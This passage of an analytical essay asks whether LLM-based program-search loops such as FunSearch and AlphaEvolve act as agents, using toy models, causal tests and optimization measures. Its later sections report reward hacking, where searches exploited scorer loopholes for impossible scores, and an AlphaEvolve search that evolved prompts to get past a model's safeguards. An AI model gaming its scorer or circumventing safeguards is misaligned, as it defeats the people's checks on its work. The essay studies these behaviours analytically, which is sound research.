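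The score-reading proposer won't do this, because its rule is to favor whichever neighbor scores better. The better neighbor gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, and climbing from program 7 to program 15 takes about 23 steps on average. If the proposer favored the worse-scoring neighbor instead, the probability would be 0.65 and the climb would take about 12 steps.

The tester could also tell the proposer that the loop will ignore its offers and return a program chosen in advance. The score-reading proposer would keep favoring the better neighbor even though its choice no longer affected the result. If the returned program is among the variables, this behavior violates the second condition for a terminal arrow, so the proposer fails even if its scores count as setting its rule. The condition is rather strict, since many people also keep making good suggestions to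 a manager who never reads them.

These checks suggest that the ladder's score-reading proposer is not an agent in the causal sense. It has a useful habit that happens to refer to scores. A real language model might do better on the ice, because it can read an explanation of the swapping and reason about it. A fairly small experiment could test this.

### Proposers that keep learning

The dispute about prompts matters less if the search retrains the proposer, as TTT-Discover does. The tester can train one copy of the model under scorer A and another under scorer B, then give both the same prompts. On the ladder, one copy would learn to offer the upper neighbor 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The model's rule would then have changed, even if everything in the prompt counts as an observation.

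The response also disappears under a constant scorer. TTT-Discover weights candidates by their scores, so a constant scorer gives them all equal weight, whatever the constant is. The model might still drift, but not because of the scorer.

The model passes this test only together with its training. If training stops, the final model is another frozen proposer, and the dispute about its prompt arises again.

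Every frozen proposer was also trained earlier, and Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Including that training makes little difference when testing an ordinary program search, because the training doesn't depend on the scorer. Google would have trained Codey the same way whatever scorer the FunSearch team later wrote for cap sets. The model and its original training might together count as an agent that pursues whatever its developers rewarded, but they don't adapt to the scorer in the loop.

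### One system at two levels of detail

Kenton and colleagues use an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, to show how the number of agents can depend on the level of detail. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state of the world and, through that state, the reward R. The critic assigns a rating Q(a), its estimate of the reward, to each action a. The actor's utility is Q(A), so it takes the action with the highest rating. The critic's utility is −(R − Q(A))², which is highest when its estimate equals the reward.

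Suppose the same actions start leading to different states. If the tester holds the critic's ratings fixed, the actor behaves as before, because it responds only to the ratings. The critic adapts, since its old estimates are now wrong. The algorithms therefore find two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accuracy, and neither has the reward as its goal. But if the modeler leaves out the critic and the utilities based on its ratings, the result is a single agent that chooses actions to get the reward.

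Kenton and colleagues call both descriptions accurate but don't prove that the simpler one is legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues do so for a small version with two actions and two states, 0 and 1. Let s_a be the chance that action a leads to state 1, and let r_0 and r_1 be the chances of a reward in the two states. An accurate critic reports

Q(a) = (1 − s_a) r_0 + s_a r_1,

which is simply the expected reward of action a. An actor that picks the highest rating therefore picks the action with the highest expected reward, whatever values s and r take. The model with one agent predicts the same action as the model with two, even after a tester changes how the world works, so it is a valid simplification.

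The ladder's loop with the blind proposer is a more extreme case of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe. A model that includes only the returned program and its score contains one agent, but adding every offer and score leaves it with none, because all the rules in the larger model are fixed.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a variable in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if the parts behind it all have fixed rules, provided the simple model preserves the information those parts receive. The proof needs this condition because it compares the parts' behavior given the same inputs. The model with only the returned program and its score doesn't preserve that information, because it leaves out the scores that reach the selector during the run, which are how the scorer influences the result. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude an agent at that level.

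A critic might object that if the loop stops looking like an agent under closer inspection, it never was one. The same objection applies to Kenton and colleagues' bandit algorithm, which also follows a fixed procedure for updating its choices and looks like an agent only when the modeler leaves out the earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning follows fixed update rules as well. Anyone who denies that the loop is an agent on these grounds should probably say the same of the bandit algorithm and reinforcement learning.

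### When the proposer and the loop share a goal

Suppose a more capable proposer passed every check by adapting to the scorer and to the ice, and by no longer favoring better programs once its offers stopped mattering. Both the proposer and the loop would then have the final score as their goal, and we couldn't use the second algorithm to determine which of them is the agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot take turns acting. Both have the same utility, but only the human knows what she wants, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. The first algorithm draws the arrows correctly, but the second assigns all four decisions, two by the human and two by the robot, to a single agent because terminal arrows connect them all to the same utility. The second algorithm would similarly merge the proposer's offers and the loop's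 choice of program into one agent pursuing a high score.

This result violates one of the correctness proof's assumptions, that separate agents have separate utilities. Kenton and colleagues hope that a later version will distinguish agents that share a utility, perhaps by checking whether each agent's decision rules depend on one another in a cycle.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that merging such agents can also lead to wrong predictions. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. Two agents who have settled on 0 may stay there, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair therefore has two stable outcomes where the single agent has one, even though the two agents share a goal. If each agent instead assumes that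 the other will respond in the best way to its choice, both pick 1, and describing them as one agent is accurate.

A program search could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the best solution requires a major rewrite whose early stages score badly. Proposing the first stage doesn't help if the selector keeps only improvements, and keeping weak programs doesn't help if the proposer offers only small changes. Both parts might work toward a higher score and still miss a solution that a single planner would have found.

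Jørgensen and colleagues also show a way to measure how much a group acts as one agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this reduced the error by 95 percent when the voting system maximized the citizens' total benefit and by 89 percent when it followed the median voter, but increased the error by 9 percent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

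They describe the simulation as a proof of concept, and the first voting system was certain to do well because its results fit their model of a country exactly. A similar experiment on a loop would still be useful. A tester could change the scorer many times, predict each result by treating the loop as a single agent that seeks a high score, and compare the errors with those of a simpler forecast.

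### How well a real search fits the assumptions

The correctness proof assumes that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, but even the ladder's loop doesn't. Suppose scorer C gives the same scores as A, except that program 0 now scores 20. The best response is to return program 0, but a run that starts at program 7 will never reach it, because the first step down lowers the score and the selector rejects it. The loop returns program 15 under both A and C, so a tester who compared only these two scorers would find no response. A real search whose output stays the same when the scorer changes may likewise be stuck, so the lack of response doesn't show that it has no goal.

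One way to deal with this is to use a weaker standard of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework allows standards such as coming close to the best result or finding one that no small change would improve. Program 15 meets the second standard under scorer C, since its only neighbor scores 14. By that standard, the ladder's loop responds rationally to A, B and C.

Another assumption is that agents never switch between equally good options without a reason. Real searches do this constantly, because they choose at random and many different programs can earn the same score. The algorithms treat any difference between two distributions as a response. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a distribution exactly would take infinitely many trials.

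FunSearch found its record cap set in only 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, about three quarters of ten-run batches would contain no record. If a tester ran two batches with the *same* scorer, there would be a 38 percent chance that exactly one contained a record. The difference between A and B therefore means little until the tester has compared it with the difference between two batches under A. Running every returned program through both scorers also helps, because the text of the programs will differ from run to run anyway.

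The method also assumes that the system has had time to adjust, so changing the scorer halfway through a run is risky. Suppose the ladder has reached program 15 under scorer A and the tester switches to B. If the loop keeps the old score of 15, program 14 now scores only 1, and the selector rejects it forever. If the loop scores its current program again, program 15 drops to 0 and the run moves down to program 0 as it should. A loop could therefore pass or fail because of how it stores old scores. Starting a new run for each scorer avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how a search adapts along the way. Jørgensen and colleagues' models don't show this either, since they describe only where learning settles.

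The correctness proof also requires that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences. An AlphaEvolve customer who notices programs earning high scores without doing the intended task will probably rewrite the scorer. If the experiment includes the customer, the scorer becomes a decision too, and the customer becomes an agent with a goal beyond the score. The tester must therefore prevent anyone from adjusting the scorer during the test.

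The last assumption is that the tester can give each variable any rule. This is unusually easy for a scorer, a short piece of code that someone wrote for the purpose. It is much harder for the proposer, because nobody can make a language model follow an arbitrary rule exactly. A tester can replace the model with simple code that follows the rule, but then the experiment no longer includes the model.

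MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method is theoretical rather than practical and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. For example, a learning proposer would pass whether it ended up offering the better neighbor 51 percent of the time or 99 percent. They suggest calculating MEG on data from interventions, which would give a graded result, but leave this to future work.

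## Counting bits of optimization and dividing the credit

Changing the scorer shows whether a system responds to it, but not how much the response achieves. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure achievement alone. The tester ranks all the possible outcomes, finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome x that the process reached, and expresses that share in bits:

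OP(x) = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x).

A result counts as 2 bits of optimization if a quarter of the possible outcomes are at least as good, and about 20 bits if only one in a million is. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because good outcomes can be extremely rare. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

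Yudkowsky's post doesn't consider program search, so the ladder figures here apply his formula to a new case. Only one of the 16 programs is as good as the best, so reaching it is worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is what MEG gives the finished loop in other units. The second-best program is worth 3 bits and the worst is worth 0. A program drawn at random still earns something for luck, on average

(1/16) × [log₂(16/1) + log₂(16/2) + … + log₂(16/16)] = 1.23 bits.

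### Weak points of the measure

The result depends heavily on what the tester expects to happen without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by replacing the share of outcomes that are at least as good with their probability under a chosen default, or reference distribution.

Suppose the ladder's selector accepted every offer and the run never ended. The blind proposer would spend equal time at all 16 programs. The score-reading proposer moves toward better programs four times as often as away from them, so it would spend four times as long at each program as at the next-worse one, and 75 percent of its time at the best. Under scorer B, the fixed-habit proposer would spend about 7 ten-billionths of its time at the best program. Reaching the best program therefore counts as 4 bits of optimization measured against the blind proposer's distribution, 0.4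 bits against the score-reading proposer's, and 30 bits against the fixed-habit proposer's under B.

Each of these figures correctly measures how surprising the result would be if that proposer worked without a selector. The choice of proposer matters even more for real code. Measured against all 200-token texts from a 50,000-token vocabulary, a uniquely best program would count as about 3,100 bits of optimization, but the search would not deserve credit for all of them, because the language model could write working code before the search began. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem, since it requires knowing which outcomes are easy to reach.

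The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If program 15 scored a thousand instead of 15, reaching it would still count as 4 bits. The measure can therefore rate a gamble above a reliable result. Returning program 14 every time gives 3 bits, while returning program 15 in 80 percent of runs and program 0 in the rest gives an average of 3.2 bits, even though the average score falls from 14 to 12. Favoring the gamble may be appropriate for a search that needs only one record-breaking program.

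*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring the fraction of the default expected score, counted from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. On the ladder, the best program contributes 15 of a total of 120, or one eighth, so it is worth 3 bits. The post rejects this fix because anyone can change the figure by inventing a terrible outcome that never happens. It claims that the invented outcome would push the figure toward zero, but on the ladder the figure rises. Adding an impossible program with a score of minus one million raises it from 3 bits to almost exactly 4, the value the original measure gives. The objection still holds, because an impossible program shouldn't change the figure at all.

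The post also considers John Wentworth's proposal to translate scores into probabilities and use them to measure optimization. Each point gained then counts as one bit, so multiplying every score by ten multiplies the measured optimization by ten.

Several of Yudkowsky's readers complained that he ignores the number of attempts, the time taken and the difficulty of the terrain. A process that climbs a single hill scores as many bits as one that finds the highest of many peaks, provided the two spaces are the same size. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the result rather than the effort, partly because effort depends on who is searching. He includes efficiency separately, in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

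A measure of optimization power implicitly includes resources such as processor time and memory only if the tester sets a deadline, although one participant in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argues that it already includes them. Under scorer B, all three of the ladder's loops score 4 bits if they run to the end. After 20 steps, they average 3.7 bits with the score-reading proposer, 1.5 with the blind one and 0.4 with the fixed-habit one.

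### What selection alone can add

Suppose a proposer writes n programs independently, without seeing any scores, and the selector simply keeps the best. The natural reference distribution is the proposer's own output, because the question is what selection adds to it. If there are no ties, a single proposal earns more than b bits with probability 2^(−b). The best of n earns more than b bits unless all n fall short, so its average is

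∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − 2^(−b))ⁿ] db = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / ln 2.

This comes to 1.4 bits for one proposal, 12.1 for 2,500 and 20.8 for a million, which is roughly how many FunSearch used on the cap set problem. Each doubling of n adds about one bit, so selection from independent proposals soon requires many more proposals for each further bit.

A similar limit applies even if the proposals aren't independent, as long as the scores don't influence them. The chance that at least one of n proposals reaches b bits, measured against their pooled distribution, is at most n × 2^(−b). The best of them therefore averages at most log₂ n + 1.44 bits, or 12.7 bits for 2,500 proposals. A higher average is possible only if the scores influence later proposals.

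The ladder is too small to show how much this influence can achieve. Drawing programs at random from the whole row finds the best one in 16 draws on average, which is fewer than any of the three loops needs. Consider instead 20 switches, each with one correct position, and a scorer that counts the correct ones. There are about a million settings, so the best is worth 20 bits. All the switches start out wrong. A blind proposer flips one at random, and the selector keeps the change only if the score rises. When j switches are still wrong, the next improvement takes 20/j proposals on average, so the whole search takes

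20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) = 72 proposals.

The best of 72 independent settings would yield only 7 bits on average. The other 13 bits come from feedback, although the proposer is never given a score. Feedback affects the proposer through the selector, which determines what it modifies next. A loop that beats the best-of-n limit must therefore be using its scores, even if the proposer has no access to them.

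Novikov and colleagues, like Yang and Shi, found that real searches do better when they build on earlier results. This shows that feedback helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from the selector's choice of program and how much from the proposer's use of what it reads.

### The ladder without selection

A more direct way to divide the credit is to switch the selector off, so that the run moves to whichever neighbor the proposer offers, better or worse. Let p again be the chance of offering the better neighbor, and let h_i be the expected number of steps to move up one place for the first time from a program i places above the worst. At the bottom, h_0 = 1/p. Anywhere else, the run slips back one place with probability 1 − p and has to regain it, so

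h_i = 1 + (1 − p)(h_{i−1} + h_i), which gives h_i = 1/p + [(1 − p)/p] h_{i−1}.

For the blind proposer, each place takes two more steps than the one before, so the total is 2 + 4 + … + 30 = 240 steps. When p is 0.8, the number of steps per place rises from 1.25 but never exceeds 1.67, and the total is about 24. When p is 0.2, each place takes five steps plus four times the number the previous place took, and the total is about 2.4 billion.

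| Proposer | Steps with selection | Steps to first arrival without selection | Average bits in the long run without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, either scorer | 30 | 240 | 1.23 |
| Fixed-habit, scorer A | 18.75 | 24.4 | 3.71 |
| Fixed-habit, scorer B | 75 | 2.4 billion | 0.03 |
| Score-reading, either scorer | 18.75 | 24.4 | 3.71 |

The last column is an average over time because a run without a selector doesn't stay at the best program after reaching it. With selection, every loop ends up with 4 bits.

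The blind proposer contributes no direction to the search. Without the selector, it takes eight times as long to reach the target and in the long run does no better than a random draw. The score-reading proposer barely needs the selector, which saves it about six steps and then keeps it from drifting away from the target. Under scorer B, the fixed-habit proposer is slow with the selector and has practically no chance of succeeding without it. Under scorer A, the fixed-habit and score-reading proposers still behave identically without the selector, so removing it can't replace reversing the scorer as a way to tell them apart.

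The selector and the score-reading proposer do overlapping work, so the credit each gets depends on which is added first. Adding selection to a blind proposer gains 2.77 bits, and then having the proposer read scores gains nothing more. In the opposite order, reading scores gains 2.47 bits and selection only 0.29. The economist Lloyd Shapley's method for sharing the gains of a joint effort averages over the possible orders, which gives 1.53 bits to selection and 1.24 to the proposer. This is a reasonable convention, but other ways of dividing the credit are also consistent with the measurements.

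A tester could try a similar experiment on a real loop by choosing stored programs at random while still showing the proposer their scores. In FunSearch, raising the selector's temperature until every cluster is about equally likely to be chosen would come close to this.

### Where real searches get their direction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, kept the selector fixed and varied the proposer. They ran 15 language models in the same loop on eight tasks: planning routes through 30 or 60 cities, writing prompts for summarizing or simplifying text, fitting equations to two sets of data, and designing packing rules for two sets of items. For each task, every model started from the same population. The selector drew parents from the top fifth of the stored solutions, favoring higher scores. In each prompt, the researchers showed the model the parents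 with their scores and asked for a better solution. Each model had two runs of 30 generations per task, and the study produced about 72,000 candidates.

A model's score without search only partly predicted its score after search. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 53.3 without search and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8. After search, the Mistral model scored 81.6, the highest of the 15 models, and GPT-4o scored 77.4. All the models used the same selector, so differences this large between them are hard to explain unless the proposer supplies some of the direction.

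Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a model's valid proposals beat the parents in the prompt. This *local refinement rate* is the closest real counterpart to p on the ladder. In a regression, ability without search and the average size of the changes together explained 20 percent of the variation in final results. Adding the refinement rate raised this to 37 percent, and neither of the other two factors remained statistically significant. Part of this relationship is almost automatic, since a final score is the sum of the improvements that led to it.

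Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention. They paired models that did about equally well without search but refined at different rates, and had the weaker refiner write a growing share of the proposals. Results worsened steadily and sharply on the 60-city routes and one of the packing tasks, and less consistently on summarization prompts. The researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the refinement rate.

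They also found that models whose proposals differed more from everything tried before did no better overall. If the proposer serves as a source of diverse programs, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it, these models should have done better, because they gave the selector more variety to choose from. Unusual proposals were more likely to set a new best only while the population remained concentrated in one region.

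None of this shows that the models were using the scores. Every prompt included scores, and Zhang and colleagues never hid or reversed them. A model with good habits, such as favoring changes that tend to shorten a route, would have a high refinement rate even if it ignored the scores, just as the fixed-habit proposer does well under scorer A. The study also used older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the rates may not hold for current proposers.

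Pelleriti and colleagues looked for the source of improvement within individual runs. They took 36 moments when a search had set a new best score and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran and almost always differed from the original. In the median case, they scored 76 percent as much as the original. They conclude that much of the gain comes from the prompt, whichever program the model writes.

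That figure is hard to interpret without the parent's score. If the parent already scored 76 percent as much as the new best, the replays would have reproduced none of the improvement. In one case the replays scored 96 percent as much as the new best, but Pelleriti and colleagues classify it as a return to the parent. We should also expect some shortfall because they chose these programs for being the best so far, and the selector keeps the best of many draws, which is usually a lucky one.

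Another experiment tuned only the numerical constants in 36 programs taken from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks. A language model identified the constants once, and then Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method that uses past scores to choose the next values to try, had 24 evaluations to improve them. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned programs compared with the best final program from the same run, 13 matched or beat it. In one case, 100 iterations of the original search had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

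A short numerical routine could therefore replace much of the later search on these tasks, so gains at that stage are poor evidence that the language model has a goal. But the routine depends on the program it starts from and can't write a new one. The experiment provides little evidence about where the structure of those programs came from.

Proposers also didn't favor the edits most likely to raise the score. Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, but replacing a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of an improvement, and making the code faster had 1.61 times the odds. Adding or removing an outside library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times, although the language model that labeled the edits was unreliable on that category when Pelleriti and colleagues checked it against a human. Proposers also restored code they had deleted, typically after about five iterations.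 In 118 of 121 runs, they did this more often as the run went on. This looks like a proposer making changes without a consistent direction while the selector keeps the improvements, though a proposer that can't see what it deleted might also restore old code even if it were aiming for a higher score.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that Yudkowsky's idea of optimization covers two rather different things. A *selection* process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only the option it finally returns matters. His main example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world and can't go back to try another, so every action matters.

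The distinction between selection and control affects how a tester counts bits. For selection, the options and the scoring rule are explicit, so the tester can compare the result with a random option. For control, the tester has to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and may also have to guess the goal. Counting is harder still if every moment of the path counts, because a tester who has only a ranking can pick out the worst or the median state along the way but can't average the states (*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, 2024).

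A program-search loop is mostly selection, since it writes out its options, scores each one and returns the best. But its space of options is less explicit than Demski's description suggests, because even a million samples cover a negligible part of the possible programs. Similarly, *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) notes that biological evolution samples only a small part of the possible DNA sequences.

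Demski adds that a good search algorithm often contains a controller that chooses what to evaluate next. Each evaluation uses resources, so these choices matter even if a bad one does no lasting harm. He doesn't discuss language models, but a proposer fits this description well. Its job as a controller is to find a good program quickly, and with selection on, the ladder's proposers differ only in how quickly they do this.

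Each agent in AgenticEvolve is a controller inside a selection process, and it adds another layer of selection by running its own small searches. Demski describes chess programs in a similar way, since they search through many possible moves before playing one.

Demski arranges controllers on a rough scale from bottle caps, through thermostats, plants and guided missiles, to chess programs. A bottle cap does its job well but cannot sense or correct anything. He thinks systems start to resemble agents before the scale reaches chess programs, and so before they contain any explicit search. He says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, which may be between two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

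If agency has more to do with control, a large number of bits is poor evidence of agency. Picking the best of a million independent proposals yields 20.8 bits, about as many as a controller would get by hitting a one-in-a-million target. But nothing in that process senses a situation and corrects course. Each proposal would have been the same whatever the others scored, and the selector compares scores only after the proposals exist.

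One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues instead that an optimizer only has to move up a ranking, whereas an agent has to choose between actions with uncertain results. To compare a 70 percent chance of a good outcome with a 60 percent chance of a better one, an agent must know how much better the second outcome is. The ladder's selector never makes such a choice, because it compares two programs whose scores it already has, but a proposer often does when choosing between a safe adjustment and a risky rewrite.

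Another commenter replied that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also only moves in one direction along a scale, yet seems to count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The ladder's loop with the blind proposer raises the same disagreement, because it passes the causal test and gets credit for all 4 bits although neither of its parts weighs an uncertain result.

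Yudkowsky considers highly optimized results strong evidence of an optimizing process, but he doesn't treat bits of optimization as sufficient to show that a system wants something. He adds that talk of what a system wants is useful only if no better description leaves wants out. A coin that always lands heads may be very improbable, but "it always lands heads" predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" does. Likewise, "it keeps the highest score" is an adequate description of a process that selects the best of a million independent proposals.

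## Disturbing a run to see whether it returns to its target

A process that draws a million independent proposals and keeps the best achieves about 20 bits of optimization, but if someone deletes the winner after the last draw, the process does nothing to replace it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) makes recovery from such disturbances the defining feature of optimization. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so even if something disturbs it on the way.

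Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly nudging an estimate x in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps pull it back and the final answer is the same. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer. The program's basin is smaller than Flint claims, which shows why a tester should measure a basin and not assume it. He allows any starting number, but a negative estimate leads the program to −√2, and at his step size an estimate of 100 makes it overshoot further with every step.

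A tree is an optimizing system because it grows back toward its full size after someone cuts it off at the base. Rolling billiard balls are not, since moving one mid-roll changes where they all come to rest.

Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part it changes, such as a robot from the vase it moves. *Retargetability*, which Kenton and colleagues call redirectability, is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Flipping one sign in a robot's code might make it push a ball to the top of a valley instead of the bottom, but no tiny change would make the ball roll uphill by itself.

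The ladder's loop meets the definition with any of the three proposers. Its basin is all sixteen programs, its target is the best one, and a minus sign in the scorer moves that target to the other end of the row. The definition is broad enough to include a ball in a valley. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions would count anything that settles into an attractor as optimization, even though people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

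Kenton and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. Redirectability doesn't settle this, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome. A tester can redirect the ladder's loop by reversing the scorer or by making the selector keep the lower score, but neither change shows whether the scorer or the selector has the goal. Flint accepts that the definition leaves this open. A person needs a liver to earn money, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

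### Five disturbances

Flint's definition suggests a protocol for testing program search, which he doesn't discuss. The tester disturbs some runs, leaves others alone, and compares the two groups after the same number of steps. Each group needs many runs because undisturbed runs also differ widely from one another.

| Disturbance | What to measure | What recovery would show |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the best program with a poor one | Steps until the old score returns | The loop corrects bad programs |
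| Delete part of the store | Final score | Progress doesn't depend on one line of descent |
| Add noise to the scores | True quality of the returned program | The loop tolerates some false feedback |
| Swap the proposer | Final score and speed | The target doesn't belong to one proposer |
| Stop and restart | Whether progress resumes | The saved state is enough to continue |

If the tester moves a ladder run back ten places after it has reached the best program, the loop returns in an average of 20 steps with the blind proposer and 12.5 with the score-reading one. With the fixed-habit proposer, it takes an average of 12.5 steps under scorer A and 50 under scorer B. The loop recovers in every case, so recovery is better evidence about the selector than about the proposer.

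Switching the selector off makes the test more informative about the proposer. The blind proposer wanders along the whole row without a target. The fixed-habit proposer does have a target, program 15, even under scorer B, where that program is the worst. It returns there from program 5 in about 17 steps and spends three quarters of its time there. This test has an advantage over the prediction tests because the tester can discover the target without listing "large numbers" as a candidate goal.

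Replacing the best program in a real loop may disturb the run very little, because the store probably still contains its parent and several near copies. The tester has to remove those as well. FunSearch regularly clears islands, but this doesn't test recovery because it never removes the best program.

The tester must also decide how small to make the target set. If the tester deleted FunSearch's whole store after it had found the record cap set, a new run would probably not find one that large, since so few of the original runs did. So the search is not robust if the target is a record, but it may well be if the target is any fairly large cap set.

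Swapping the proposer partway through a ladder run changes only its speed. From program 7 under scorer A, the score-reading proposer needs 10 more steps and the blind one 16. Real loops can also work with a changing mixture of models. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only expensive models than when it occasionally used a cheap one too, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety. But the ladder's loop would get stuck if its proposer never offered a better program.

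### Noise on the ladder

Noise in the scores is harder to correct than a bad program because the loop uses the scores to make corrections. Suppose the ladder's scorer ranks programs in reverse on a fraction e of steps. On those steps the selector accepts worse programs and rejects better ones, and the score-reading proposer also follows the false ranking.

Let r be the chance of moving to the better neighbor divided by the chance of moving to the worse one. In the long run, the loop spends r times as long at each program as at the next-worse one. If r is well above 1, it spends about 1 − 1/r of its time at the best program.

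| Proposer | r | Time at best program, 10% errors | Time at best program, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | (1 − e)/e | 89% | 57% |
| Score-reading | (1 − e)/e | 89% | 57% |
| Fixed-habit, scorer A | 4(1 − e)/e | 97% | 89% |
| Fixed-habit, scorer B | (1 − e)/(4e) | 56% | 0.01% |

The most robust loop is the one whose proposer ignores the scores and happens to favor the right direction. Reading the scores speeds up the search but protects against false scores no better than choosing by coin toss. Robustness to noise is therefore a poor measure of how closely a proposer pursues the score. Noise still distinguishes the fixed-habit proposer from the score-reading one under scorer A, where they otherwise make identical offers.

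Each loop loses its target when r falls below 1. This happens at an error rate of 50 percent with the blind and score-reading proposers, and at 20 percent with the fixed-habit proposer under B. At a 30 percent error rate, the fixed-habit loop under B spends 42 percent of its time at the worst program.

The ladder compares its programs again at every step, so later steps can undo an error. Many real loops score a program once and keep the result, so a program that scores well by luck keeps its high score. If 2,500 programs were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer's score would be about 3.5 standard deviations too high.

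Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem in a run of about that size. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes that read a language model's internal activity and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The run scored roughly 2,500 designs. The best score improved sharply early on, but they think this came from "climbing randomness", because training the same design from different random starting points gives different results. The evolved designs improved less on separate test data than the scores had suggested. The researchers reduced the noise by training each candidate several times before scoring it.

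### Damage that a loop can't repair

A loop can correct a bad program because the scorer gives it a low score, but it has no comparable signal when the scorer itself breaks. If the ladder's scorer started giving every program the same score, the run would stop making progress. FunSearch has no second standard for checking its scorer. It also cannot prevent a shutdown or restart itself afterward, although an operator could resume the search from saved programs.

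Flint would call such a loop highly dualistic because it tolerates damage to the stored programs but not to the scorer or selector, much as a robot can cope with someone moving the vase but not with a cut wire. This fragility is weak evidence against agency, since damage to a single organ can also stop a person.

The loop's failure to detect a broken scorer matters more. A baker whose scale breaks may see that the dough looks wrong, because she wants good bread and has other evidence about it. A simple loop has only the score, so its target is better described as "a high score from whatever scorer is running" than as "good programs".

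That narrows the goal but doesn't show that there isn't one. The same is true if a system doesn't resist shutdown, since a system whose goal covered only the current run would have no reason to protect a future one. A system with no goal wouldn't resist either, so a lack of resistance can't distinguish the two. A tester would learn more from a system that has a way to notice the fault. In AgenticEvolve, for example, a tester could break the official scorer and see whether the agents still trust it when their own experiments contradict it.

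### Using loopholes to find the target

When a scorer has a loophole that allows reward hacking, a program can score highly without doing what the user wanted. The tester can then see whether the loop moves toward a high score or toward what the user wanted.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. Some programs exploited scorers that checked a condition only at selected points, though it had to hold everywhere. Others exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the set-up.

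Georgiev and colleagues' clearest case was the first problem they tried, about how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that the relevant quantity can't exceed 0.411. The scorer estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size, a restriction that had worked well on related problems.

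Kramár and colleagues had a similar experience when they used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Their scorer counted a missing response as a success, and the search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem, which suggests that the search had produced these prompts because they scored well and had no separate tendency to crash servers.

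These cases are good evidence that the loop's target is the scorer's output, but much weaker evidence about the proposer, which may have understood the loophole or found it by chance. Suppose a bug in the ladder's scorer A gives program 3 a score of 100. A run that starts at program 0 will end at program 3 with any proposer, even the blind one. A run that starts at program 5 or above will never reach program 3, because the selector rejects the lower-scoring programs in between.

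Only program 4 lies on the border between the two basins. From there, the score-reading proposer takes the loophole 80 percent of the time, the blind one 50 percent and the fixed-habit one 20 percent. To look for the same difference in a real proposer, a tester could plant a loophole and compare how often it appears in programs written with and without scores in the prompt.

Features that don't affect the score are also informative. Late in the run of 2,500 probe designs, the best programs began to contain strange comments about things like "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues attribute these to a prompt that asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. Comments don't change how a program runs, so selection by score didn't work against them, and they could pass from one program to the next.

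The search still appeared to work despite the oddity. A design from the end of the run had a weighted error of 2.53 percent on test data, compared with 2.87 percent for an earlier one and 3.53 percent for the starting design, although the uncertainties are wide. The comments seem to reflect the proposer's instructions, while the loop selected designs by score.

### Does robustness require a model of the world?

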